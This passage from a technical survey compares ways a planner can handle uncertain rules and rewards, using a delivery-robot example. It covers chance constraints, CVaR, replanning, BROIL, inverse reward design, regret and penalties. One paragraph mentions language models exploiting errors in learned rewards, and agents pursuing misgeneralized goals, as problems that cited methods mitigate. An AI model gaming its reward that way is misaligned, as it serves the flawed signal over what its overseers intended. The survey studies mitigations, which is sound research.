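The slot in the bookcase task doesn't move, so the true risk is probably much lower than the bound. Enwerem and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't account for the dependence between overlapping plans. However, the total risk can still exceed 0.05 when the slot is fixed, because each plan could be unsafe for a different 5% of slot positions. Similarly, the courtyard and the ramp are each acceptable alone for the delivery robot with ε = 0.08, but using both over several trips raises the total risk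 to 0.10.

The company can prevent this by deciding in advance which hypotheses the robot may disregard. If every plan must obey H1, H2 and H4, only H3 can cause a violation, and the total risk stays at 0.08 for any number of trips. A fixed credible set has this advantage over a chance constraint that allows different plans to disregard different hypotheses. The calculation holds only while the posterior stays the same.

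## Keeping or changing the plan as the posterior changes

A criterion is time-consistent if the plan it selects at the start is still the one it selects at later steps. Chance constraints and CVaR limits are not time-consistent. A robot can start on the best available plan, learn something on the way, and find that the same limit now rules out the rest of it.

### A sign on the way to the courtyard

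Suppose a sign stands halfway to the courtyard, 7 minutes into the 14-minute trip, and shows whether H3 is true. Driving up to the sign breaks no rule. With ε = 0.10, the best plan at the start is to cross the courtyard whatever the sign shows, because this takes 14 minutes and has a violation probability of 0.08.

With probability 0.08, the robot reaches the sign and learns that the courtyard is off limits. If it keeps to its plan, it drives in, although a violation is now certain. If it plans afresh with ε = 0.10, it turns back and takes the ramp, which H3 allows. That trip takes 34 minutes (7 out, 7 back and 20 by the ramp), but it is rare, so the average rises only to

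0.92 × 14 + 0.08 × 34 = 15.6 minutes.

The two decisions differ because a chance constraint limits the probability of violation averaged over everything the robot might learn. At the start, that average is 0.92 × 0 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.08, so the safe trips keep it low enough to permit a violation that is certain in the other 8% of cases. Once the robot has read the sign, the safe trips are impossible, so they no longer lower the average. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) cites a definition of time consistency that excludes this, because it says the best decision should not depend on scenarios already known to be impossible.

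CVaR limits have the same problem. Suppose the only sign stands 10 minutes along the route to the ramp and shows whether H4 is true. With β = 0.90, driving up the ramp whatever the sign shows has a CVaR of 0.8, which is within budget. If the sign shows that H4 is true, the cost of driving up the ramp is certain to be 4, so a robot that replans turns back and takes the corridor, which takes 30 minutes in total. This raises the average trip time from 20 minutes to 20.2.

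### Limits on average cost

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that when a CMDP limits how often the agent visits certain states on average, its only optimal policy can violate Bellman's principle. Under that principle, the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any state the plan leads to.

Chong and colleagues work through his example. An agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. With probability 0.5, it enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in them whatever it does. Otherwise it chooses between a region that pays $10 per step and one that pays $20 but where it spends 10% of its time in bad states. Calculated from the start, choosing the $20 region means an average of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15% of time in bad states, which is over the limit. But if the calculation starts when the agent makes the choice, the figure is 10%,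 which is within the limit, so the agent should choose the $20 region.

Haviv's agent has to be too strict because it could have had bad luck, even though it didn't. The delivery robot, in contrast, may enter the courtyard because it could have had better luck. Chong and his co-authors give another example of excessive laxity, in which a person limits the average risk of going broke before retirement. Winning the lottery is so unlikely that a winner's behaviour barely affects this average, so under the optimal plan a winner squanders the money.

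### Replanning can make things worse

A robot that keeps replanning can do worse than one that never does. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover choosing between two tunnels, with a limit of 5 on expected wheel damage. The best fixed plan is to head for tunnel A and go through even if the rover sees evidence of rocks, which raises the expected damage to 8. In a simplified version, this plan earns 12 on average. A rover that replans after seeing the evidence gives up on tunnel A, and it averaged only 6.12. Heading for tunnel A was worthwhile only if the rover would go through despite the evidence. The replanning rover would have earned 10 by choosing tunnel B at the start.

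Replanning can also push the total risk above the allowed limit. Suppose a route passes three gates, each independently off limits with probability 0.08, and the robot can bypass any of them by taking a few extra minutes. With ε = 0.10, it can use only one gate, because using two has a risk of 0.154. It plans to use the first and bypass the rest. After passing the first gate, it replans with the full ε of 0.10, counts only the risk ahead, and decides to use the second. It does the same at the third. Each plan met the limit, but the total risk is 1 − 0.92³ = 0.22. The bookcase controller of Enwerem and colleagues has the same weakness, because it gives each new plan the full risk level.

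### Committing, or carrying the remaining risk

The simplest remedy is to commit to the first plan. This gives the best average time the original limit allows, 14 minutes in the courtyard example, but the robot must sometimes knowingly break a rule.

Another remedy is to make the remaining risk part of the state. Let b be the robot's belief, including the probability that it has already broken a rule, and let b_o be its belief after observation o. The planner solves

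V(b, ε) = max over a and ε_o of { r(b, a) + Σ_o P(o | b, a) V(b_o, ε_o) }

subject to Σ_o P(o | b, a) ε_o ≤ ε.

At the end of the trip, the probability of a violation must be at most the remaining ε. This limit stops the robot from using all three gates, because using the first leaves too little allowed risk to use another.

Carrying the risk forward makes the original plan consistent without changing what the robot does. The planner sets a limit of ε_o = 1 for the case where H3 is true, which uses 0.08 of the total and leaves about 0.022 for the other case. If H3 is true, the robot reads the sign, is allowed to violate the constraint with probability 1, and drives on instead of turning back.

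### Why the CVaR version is harder

For CVaR, the share of worst outcomes, y = 1 − β, could take the place of ε. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, do this with the imaginary adversary described earlier. Written for costs, their recursion is

V(s, y) = min over a of { c(s, a) + max over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) V(s′, y ξ(s′)) }.

The adversary multiplies the probability of each next state s′ by ξ(s′), which can be at most 1/y, and the new probabilities must sum to 1. The updated y tracks how much the adversary can still change the probabilities.

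*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that this recursion can give the wrong answer, however finely the planner divides y. In the paper's example, the agent wants the highest average reward in its worst half of outcomes. A coin toss puts it in one of two states. The first pays 10, and in the second the agent can take either 0 or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4. The worst half averages −14 with the gamble and 0 without it, so the best possible value is 0, but the recursion returns 4.

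The error arises because the recursion picks the best action separately for each way the adversary could use its power, whereas a real agent must choose one action without seeing what the adversary does. The recursion is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy. Hau and his co-authors also prove that a similar recursion is correct for optimising value-at-risk, the quantile that a chance constraint limits. In that recursion the planner divides the risk, so no adversary's choice comes between the division and the action.

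Their criticism also doesn't apply to an older method, by Bäuerle and Ott (2011), which carries the accumulated cost or reward instead of the risk level. For costs over T steps, it can be written as

V_t(s, w) = min over a of E[V_{t+1}(s′, w − c(s, a))], with V_T(s, w) = max(0, −w).

Here w is the threshold η from the CVaR formula minus the cost so far. The planner chooses η to minimise η + V_0(s_0, η) / (1 − β). If CVaR is a constraint rather than the objective, the planner can multiply this expression by a multiplier and add it to its objective.

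The method adds a continuous variable, which makes the problem much larger. It also requires the agent to know its cost so far. The delivery robot doesn't know this cost, so it would have to track a separate running cost for each hypothesis.

### Planning for what the agent will learn

A Bayes-adaptive planner includes the history of observations in the state, so its plan specifies what to do after each thing it might learn. Rigter and colleagues combined this approach with Chow and colleagues' recursion and used tree search to find good actions for the agent and the adversary.

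They tested the method on two tasks with unknown probabilities. In a betting game, the agent started with 10 units of money and could bet in each of six rounds, with favourable but uncertain odds. In a driving task, it had to learn how long four types of road take to cross. The table compares 2,000 runs of the method with 2,000 runs of a similar planner that maximises the mean.

| Task and tail protected | Risk-averse planner: tail average | Risk-averse planner: mean | Mean-maximising planner: tail average | Mean-maximising planner: mean |
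|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, worst 20% | 20.1 | 46.8 | 17.1 | 59.4 |
| Betting, worst 3% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 59.4 |
| Driving, worst 20% | 27.8 | 38.3 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| Driving, worst 3% | 23.5 | 29.6 | 5.6 | 50.2 |

Protecting the worst 3% of betting runs eliminated nearly all the profit, because the agent hardly ever risked its money. The driving results are more encouraging. Performance in the worst 3% of runs improved fourfold, while the mean reward fell by about 40%.

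Another planner used the same risk level but replaced the uncertain odds with their average. It lost everything in the worst 3% of its betting runs because it underestimated the chance of repeated losses. This is the same mistake as treating a fixed, unknown rule as if it were redrawn on every trip.

Hau and colleagues give a counterexample that refutes the optimality claims of several methods, including this one. The measured returns remain valid because they come from simulated runs, but a better plan may exist. In both tasks, the agent can also observe the outcomes of its actions. A delivery robot that is never told about its violations can only plan to learn from other sources, such as the sign.

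### Applying the limit after every observation

Ho and colleagues propose a stricter way to carry a budget. The expected cost of the whole run must stay within the limit after every possible history, so a good outcome in one case can't make room for a bad one in another. If d_t is the remaining budget, b_t the belief and C(b_t, a_t) the expected cost of the next action, then

d_{t+1} = (d_t − C(b_t, a_t)) / γ,

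and the expected cost from each point onwards must be at most d_t. Dividing by γ corrects for discounting.

They compared a planner that follows this rule with one that limits expected cost only at the start, each with and without replanning. Each entry shows the mean reward, then the share of runs in which the remaining budget fell below zero.

| Task | Fixed plan | Replanned at each step | Limit after every observation |
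|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Avoiding a hidden tiger | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
| Collecting rocks, small | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
| Collecting rocks, medium | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| Collecting rocks, large | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
| Tunnels | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

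Replanning reduced violations on five tasks but increased them on the small rock-collecting task, where it also lost most of the reward. The stricter rule had no violations, but the test favours it because the other planners were not designed to keep every history within budget. Its lower rewards may be partly due to a weaker solver. On the medium rock-collecting task with the limit effectively removed, its solver found a policy with a value of 14.9 in five minutes, compared with 23.9 for a standard unconstrained solver.

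The same idea works for a chance constraint. After every observation, the probability of a violation anywhere on the trip, past or future, must be at most ε. The delivery robot then turns back at the sign, because driving on would raise that probability to 1. It also bypasses the second and third gates, because the risk from the first still counts.

This rule can leave the robot with no acceptable plan. If someone tells the robot that the gate it has just used was forbidden, nothing it does can bring the probability of a violation below 1. Haviv's example has the same problem, because the agent may enter the region with 20% bad time without choosing to. Chong and colleagues recommend constraining only what decisions can still affect. For the robot, this could mean not counting a violation that is already certain. It should still count past risks that remain unresolved, or it will again use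 all three gates.

### Nested risk measures

A nested risk measure applies CVaR, or another measure, at every step to the risk of everything that follows. Ruszczyński developed this approach for Markov decision processes in 2010. For a fixed policy, the recursion is

R_t(s) = c(s, a) + CVaR_β(R_{t+1}(s′)),

where CVaR is taken over the next state s′. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that repeat a one-step measure in this way.

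The consistency applies to a planner that minimises the nested risk. If the planner only checks the risk against a limit at the start, the inconsistency returns, so the limit has to hold at every step. In the example with the sign on the way to the ramp, the nested CVaR of driving on regardless is still 0.8 at the start and 4 after bad news.

Nested measures are usually stricter. Suppose a trip has ten steps, each with an independent 0.1 probability of a wheel slip that costs 1. With β = 0.90, the CVaR of the total cost is about 2.8. The nested CVaR is 10, which is the total cost if the wheels slip at every step, an event with a probability of one in ten billion. β is also harder to explain to a site manager, because 0.90 no longer refers to the worst tenth of trips.

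Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a nested CVaR to a posterior over unknown models θ:

V(s) = max over a of CVaR_β over θ of { r_θ(s, a) + γ E_θ[V(s′)] }.

CVaR here is the average of the lowest values, since these are rewards. The recursion draws a new θ from the posterior at every step, which doesn't suit a rule that stays fixed. In the earlier aisle, exactly one of ten cells is forbidden, so the true total cost is always 1. Treating costs the same way as in the recursion gives an undiscounted total of 10 at β = 0.90.

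The agent updates its posterior between episodes, so it becomes less cautious as it learns. Wang and Zhou prove that for a fixed policy, the average pessimism shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. By their formula, raising β from 0.50 to 0.99 makes the pessimism 3.3 times larger, and offsetting this increase takes about 11 times as much data.

One test of the method used a slippery 4 × 4 grid with holes that trap the agent. When attempts to leave a hole succeeded 10% of the time, β = 0.99 lost the least reward during learning. When they succeeded 60% or 80% of the time, β = 0.80 was the best of the four levels tested. In a separate task with ten options, β = 0.90 did best for roughly the first 50,000 rounds but worst by 200,000. Strong caution therefore seems most useful when data are scarce.

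### Is inconsistency a defect?

One defence of the fixed plan is that it meets the designer's specification exactly. A company that accepts violations at 8% of its sites gets the fastest trips possible within its limit of ε = 0.10. The objection is that few people who set that limit mean to let a robot drive past a sign that forbids entry.

If a violation counts as h minutes, as before, the fixed plan is the best choice only when h is between about 13 and 20. Below 13, the robot should use the corridor. Above 20, it should plan to turn back if necessary, which adds 1.6 minutes on average before the trip and removes a 0.08 probability of a violation. The threshold is also 20 at the sign, where turning back takes 27 more minutes and driving on takes 7. The decision is the same at both times because the robot minimises an expected total, so what might have happened elsewhere doesn't change the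 comparison. The range that favours the fixed plan is narrow, and a designer who worries about violations would probably not choose a value in it.

Changing course at the sign is therefore reasonable, but a robot can also overreact to new information. Suppose ε = 0.02 and the robot is halfway along the 20-minute ramp route when the manager radios that H3 is false. The probability of H4 rises from 0.02 to 0.0217, because the remaining hypotheses share H3's probability. The ramp's risk now exceeds the limit, so a robot that replans goes back and takes the courtyard. It travels for another 24 minutes instead of 10 to avoid a risk that has hardly changed. A designer could prevent this by letting the robot abandon a plan only if switching reduces the risk by a worthwhile amount.

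When the designer can foresee what the robot might learn, it is better to include the response in the first plan. This helps cautious robots most. A robot that obeys all four hypotheses takes the 40-minute detour if there is no sign. With the sign, it can head for the courtyard and turn back if H3 is true, which breaks no rule under any hypothesis and takes 15.6 minutes on average. On later trips it already knows whether H3 is true, so the average falls to about 14.5 minutes.

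## Whether methods for uncertain rewards carry over

A separate literature deals with uncertain rewards, and many of its methods also start from a posterior, in this case over reward functions. The delivery company could use these methods if it converted rule violations into lost minutes. Suppose it counts each unit of cost as 30 lost minutes, and the robot minimises the average of its mean loss and its loss in the worst 5% of the posterior. The robot then takes the detour, because its loss is 40, against 45.2 for the ramp. If the detour took 50 minutes, the robot would switch to the ramp. A robot with a CVaR limit at β = 0.95 would keep to the detour however long it was.

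### Weighing the mean against the tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed the rule used in this example, which they call BROIL. The planner draws reward functions R from a posterior or a prior and solves:

maximise λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_β[ψ(π, R)]

Here ψ(π, R) measures how well policy π does under reward R, and CVaR is the average of the lowest values because higher rewards are better. With λ = 1 the objective is only the mean, and with λ = 0 it is only the CVaR. The problem is a linear program much like the one for a CVaR limit, and a laptop can solve it for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

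In one test, a factory had to decide when to replace parts in machines that age through four stages. Doing nothing costs little on average, but its cost has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. Brown and his co-authors drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and set β = 0.99, so the tail consisted of 20 samples. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced a part. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ gave a much better tail with slightly lower average return.

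### Why one version crosses a doubtful cell

A second test used a small grid with white and red cells of unknown cost. The single demonstration stayed on white cells, but it didn't show what to do in a corner where the shortest way out crossed red ones. Brown and colleagues compared two versions of BROIL, using 2,000 posterior samples and β = 0.95. The absolute version sets ψ to the policy's return, and the regret version subtracts the demonstrator's return. At λ = 0, the absolute version still crossed one red cell, but the regret version avoided them all.

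To see why, suppose, in a simplified case, that a shortcut crosses one white cell and one red cell, but the demonstrator took a longer route across five white cells.

| | White costs 1, red costs 5 | White costs 3, red costs 4 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, total cost | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Long way, total cost | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Shortcut, relative to demonstrator | 1 | −8 | 1 |
| Long way, relative to demonstrator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

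The shortcut is safer if we measure total cost, because white cells might also have a high cost and the long way crosses more of them. But if we compare each route with the demonstrator, only the shortcut could do worse.

The comparison also included a worst-case method and a risk-neutral one. The worst-case method avoided red cells, but it also tried to match how often the demonstrator visited each kind of cell, so it moved erratically and didn't always finish quickly. The risk-neutral method sometimes took shortcuts through red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit. Both versions of BROIL had better returns across the posterior, partly because BROIL optimised for that posterior and the other two methods didn't.

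### Learning from a few preferences

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) extended the method to neural networks in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Their version, PG-BROIL, scores each batch of runs under every sampled reward, then gives extra weight in the next update to the rewards on which the current policy does worst. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.95, a reward in the tail counts 21 times as much as one outside it.

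In one task, a simulated robot had to collect rubbish without entering a grey border, after seeing only three pairs of demonstrations ranked by a person. In another, a robot arm had to reach a target, sometimes past a region that no demonstration had entered. The table compares PG-BROIL with copying the demonstrations and with maximising the mean reward under the posterior.

| Average per episode | Copying | Mean reward | PG-BROIL |
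|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish collected | 3.4 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Steps in grey border | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Arm: steps in unseen region | 11.3 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Arm: steps at target | 39.9 | 94.5 | 102.0 |

On the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, and the best of five other methods scored 1.7. These are large gains, although the gap in steps at the target is small compared with the variation between episodes. For the rubbish task and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report results for the best λ they tried. A designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose λ that way. Training also became unstable when λ was close to 0. In a navigation test, λ = 0 gave a worse mean and tail than λ = 0.2.

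The arm's unseen region resembles the courtyard, because the demonstrations gave no information about it. The posterior allowed weights from −1 to +1 for entering it, and the mean happened to be positive, so the mean-reward planner often went in.

### A reward written without lava in mind

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider a designer who writes a reward for a robot expected to cross grass and dirt, but the robot then meets lava. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. A possible true reward is more probable if following the written reward would also score well on that true reward in the environments the designer had in mind. Those environments contained no lava, so every weight on lava fits the evidence equally well.

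The robot then draws rewards from this posterior and plans for the worst of them. In the tests, 5% of each new map was lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava. The worst-case planner reliably avoided it when it could sense terrain types directly, but did less well when the terrain was first labelled by a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and targets.

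The researchers tried taking the worst reward over a whole trajectory and separately at each step. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, like the combined map that gives each place its highest cost under any hypothesis. This version worked better here because the whole-trajectory version needs a single sample that captures the worst case for every terrain type.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot of this kind also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold. This objection is weaker for constraints. An unfamiliar place is either allowed or forbidden, so a robot that avoids it loses at most the known reward available there.

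### Regret, and which questions to ask

Instead of its lowest possible reward, a planner can limit its regret, here the shortfall from the best policy for the true reward. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, look for the policy that solves

min over π, max over r in the plausible set of { max over π′ of J_r(π′) − J_r(π) }.

They used regret to decide what to ask a person. They asked whether a particular reward was at least some value, choosing rewards that mattered to the current plan or to the alternative that could outperform it by the most. On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, having removed only about a third of the uncertainty. On a computing task with 900 unknown rewards, it asked about 12% of them, while a similar method based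 on the worst-case reward asked about 68%.

This way of choosing questions also works well for constraints. Suppose the delivery robot may ask the site manager about one route and must then obey the constraints under every remaining hypothesis.

| Question | Average trip afterwards (minutes) | Largest regret (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the corridor allowed? | 13.8 | 6 |
| Is the courtyard allowed? | 14.5 | 4 |
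| Is the ramp allowed? | 19.8 | 10 |

Regret here is the time lost compared with the fastest permitted route. Asking about the corridor gives the shortest average trip, and asking about the courtyard gives the smallest possible regret. Asking any of the three questions is much better than taking the 40-minute detour without asking.

### More recent work on uncertain rewards

Training a language model on human feedback creates the same problem, because the model can exploit errors in a learned reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common precautions are versions of one formula. They replace the uncertain reward r with

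−b log E[e^(−r/b)],

where b is a positive number. A very large b gives the mean and a b close to zero gives the lowest plausible reward. In between, if r is normally distributed, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2b. With other distributions, subtracting the variance can give a score below every estimate in the ensemble. The safety margins described earlier have a similar weakness. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces rewards where the people labelling the data disagree.

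*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) samples N reward functions and optimises for the k worst. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) extends this to agents that may never observe some of their rewards. The delivery robot is in a similar position, since nobody tells it when it breaks a rule.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn a substitute goal, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually is. They prove that if situations that distinguish the two goals are rare enough in training, a policy that nearly maximises average reward can pursue the wrong goal, while one that nearly minimises the largest regret can't. In their grid experiments, regret-based training was more robust, though it didn't always succeed. However,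 the method needs a reliable reward signal in those rare situations, and a robot with inferred constraints has no equivalent signal.

### A worst-case constraint may leave no plan

With K possible rewards r_1, …, r_K, a worst-case planner solves:

maximise t

subject to Σ r_i(s, a) x(s, a) ≥ t for every i

where x is an occupancy measure. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives this linear program and proves that the best policy needs to consider only the current state. Every policy satisfies the inequalities for some t, because the planner can lower t until they hold. A best policy therefore always exists when there are finitely many states and actions and the set of rewards is closed and bounded.

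The worst-case constraint problem may be infeasible because its budget d is fixed, whereas t in this problem is adjustable. Making the budget adjustable too turns the constraint problem into minimising the worst-case cost, one of the fallback rules compared earlier. This rule always returns a plan, but it does not show when no plan is known to be safe.

### Making up for a bad outcome

High rewards in one place can compensate for low rewards in another. In one of PG-BROIL's navigation tests, each step in a grey region brought a bonus of 40 or 50 with a total probability of 0.70, nothing with probability 0.20, or a penalty of 40 or 500 with probability 0.05 each. The mean was +5, so a risk-neutral robot drove straight through, while more cautious ones went round.

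Suppose λ = 0.5 and β = 0.90. The worst tenth averages −270, so a step in the region scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−270) = −132.5 and the robot stays out. If both bonuses were 400 higher, the score would be +7.5 and the robot would go in, although the probability of a loss would still be 0.10. If the losses instead meant that the ground was forbidden, a chance-constrained planner with ε = 0.05 would stay out however large the bonuses were, because 0.10 exceeds 0.05.

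A constraint on average cost lets low-cost runs offset high-cost ones, but it doesn't let higher reward make up for exceeding the limit. A hard constraint allows neither kind of offsetting.

### What to compare a plan with

Regret requires a baseline. BROIL's regret version uses the demonstrator, and Regan and Boutilier use the best policy for each reward. A constraint doesn't need a baseline because its budget already provides a reference point. For the delivery robot, subtracting the demonstrators' cost would change nothing, because the detour has zero cost under every hypothesis. The argument for BROIL's path through a red cell also no longer applies if the demonstrators obeyed the rules, because the ground they crossed can't be forbidden.

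Minimising regret can't replace a constraint either. If each unit of cost counts as 10 lost minutes, the corridor's largest regret is 16 minutes and the detour's is 30. The robot would take the corridor, despite a 0.38 probability of breaking a rule, because the detour wastes 30 minutes if there was no rule.

A better approach is to keep the rule as a constraint and use regret only to choose among the plans that obey it. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2022) do this in *To Explore or Not to Explore* for robots with incomplete maps. Their plans must complete the task in every possible map, and regret applies only to path length. In one example, checking for a shortcut adds 2 units to the path if a wall blocks it and saves 7 if not. A planner that minimises the longest possible path never checks, but one that minimises the largest possible regret does, because that regret is 2 if it checks and 7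 if it doesn't.

### What counts as the worst reward

Adding a constant to a known reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change which policies are optimal. Demonstrations of optimal behaviour therefore can't determine the constant or the scale, but the worst case depends on both.

Suppose route A scores 3 and route B scores 1 under one possible reward function, while A scores 0 and B scores 1 under another. A worst-case planner picks B, because its lowest score is 1 and A's is 0. Adding 10 to both scores under the second function leaves the difference between the routes unchanged, so that function still fits the same demonstrations. But the lowest score is now 3 for A and 1 for B, so the planner switches to A.

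Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and tried three reference points. They got the best results by measuring rewards relative to average behaviour in the training environment, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, also lists comparison with baseline features as an option. Subtracting a baseline removes the constant but not the scale. In the original example, with the two rewards equally likely, A has the higher mean, 1.5 against 1. Multiplying the second reward by 10 raises B's mean to 5.5, so the scale matters even when plans are compared by their mean reward. Javed and colleagues fixed the scale in the arm task by giving every set of reward weights the same length, but this is a convention, and a different one could change the plan.

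Constraints are less exposed to this problem. Doubling both a cost function and its budget leaves the same policies permitted. Worst-case planning and chance constraints depend only on whether a policy is within budget, so the doubling doesn't affect them. CVaR limits and safety margins depend on the size of the cost, so they have the same weakness as rewards when there is no known way to compare violations across hypotheses. A cost learned from people's comparisons, like the one in the language-model method of Chittepu and colleagues, has no natural zero either.

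### Hedging by tossing a coin

Randomising can protect an agent against an uncertain reward. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives none, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it always chooses the same action, it could get no reward, whereas choosing at random each time guarantees an average of 0.5 per step. BROIL's factory policy also hedges by replacing parts only some of the time.

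Suppose a robot has two routes and two equally likely hypotheses, each of which forbids a different route. Using a forbidden route costs 2, and the budget is 1. If the robot tosses a coin to choose a route before every trip, its expected cost is 0.5 × 2 = 1 under either hypothesis, so it meets the budget on average even though half of its trips break the rule.

Tossing the coin before each trip makes at least one violation more likely over several trips. A robot that always takes the same route has a 0.5 probability of never breaking the rule. With a fresh toss each time, that probability is 0.5 after one trip, 0.03 after five and 0.001 after ten. The expected number of violations is the same either way. If only the total damage matters, the coin helps by making it unlikely that every trip is a violation. If the first violation does the harm, the robot should pick one route and stay with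 it.

An agent that can observe its reward can do better than randomise forever. It can try one action, see whether it is rewarded, and then stick with the better action, but the delivery robot can't do this.

### When a penalty can replace a constraint

These differences are largely superficial for a known rule about forbidden states, because a large enough penalty turns the constraint into a reward. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) derives conditions under which a penalty is large enough to make the best policy for the penalised reward safe. In theory, any larger penalty also works. For example, if the delivery robot knew that H2 was true, any penalty above 4 minutes per forbidden trip would keep it out of the corridor, which saves 4 minutes over the courtyard.

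A budget on average cost needs a more exact penalty. Suppose only the corridor and the detour are open, and the corridor has a known cost of 2. With a budget of 1, the best policy uses each route half the time. If the penalty is below 15 minutes per unit of cost, the robot always takes the corridor and exceeds the budget. If the penalty is above 15, it always takes the detour. At exactly 15, all mixtures of the two routes score the same, so the penalty alone doesn't lead the robot to the best one.

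Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, explain that in convex problems the right penalty coefficient makes the constrained solution one of the best penalised solutions, but in other problems there may be no such coefficient. Even when one exists, finding it takes work. In an example the paper reproduces, a designer had to train a neural network seven times to bring the share of its parameters in use within one percentage point of a 50% target. Primal-dual methods avoid this search by adjusting the coefficient during training.

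### What a posterior does to the penalty

Uncertainty about the rule makes the penalty much harder to set. If H4 were certain, any penalty above 20 minutes would make the robot prefer the detour to the ramp. At H4's actual probability of 0.02, the penalty has to exceed the 1,000 minutes calculated earlier, and at 0.002 it would have to exceed 10,000. If the posterior contains hypotheses of ever smaller probability, there may be no finite penalty that makes the robot obey the rules in all of them.

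An infinite penalty would make the robot obey every constraint that has nonzero probability, if some plan obeys them all. If no plan does, every plan scores minus infinity, so the penalty can't distinguish between them (*The Weakest Link*, 2026). With a large finite penalty, the robot instead chooses the plan least likely to violate a constraint.

Some chance-constrained plans also can't be reproduced by penalizing violations, whatever the penalty. Suppose the ramp took 36 minutes instead of 20. With ε = 0.05, the robot would still take it, since the only other acceptable route is the 40-minute detour. But no penalty would make the robot choose the ramp. Below 325 minutes per violation, the courtyard or the corridor scores better than the ramp, and above 325 the detour does.

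A defender of penalties could reply that if a violation is as bad as losing a fixed number of minutes, some other route is always better than the ramp, and the cap on probability makes the robot choose badly. This argument is good when the company can state that number, but weaker when the cap comes from a permit or a safety standard, because the company then has no authority to trade violations for time. Ramirez and colleagues add that relaxing a rule by lowering its penalty can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is visible to everyone.

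Combining a penalty with a tail measure can also make the planner ignore differences in violation probability. Suppose the ramp and the detour are both closed, every violation carries the same penalty, and the robot considers only the worst 5% of the posterior. The corridor and the courtyard have violation probabilities of 0.38 and 0.08, so for both routes the worst 5% consists entirely of violations. The robot therefore takes the corridor to save 4 minutes, however large the penalty is. Giving the mean some weight, as BROIL does, corrects this. With λ = 0.5, any penalty above about 27 minutes sends the robot through the courtyard.

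Large penalties can also make training updates noisier and the resulting policy too cautious, according to *CSPO* (2026). *Safe Value Functions* therefore recommends the smallest penalty that is large enough. If the rule is known, a penalty of a few minutes may be enough, but an unlikely rule can require a penalty hundreds of times larger. In that case, it is probably better to keep the constraint explicit and let a primal-dual method adjust the penalty.
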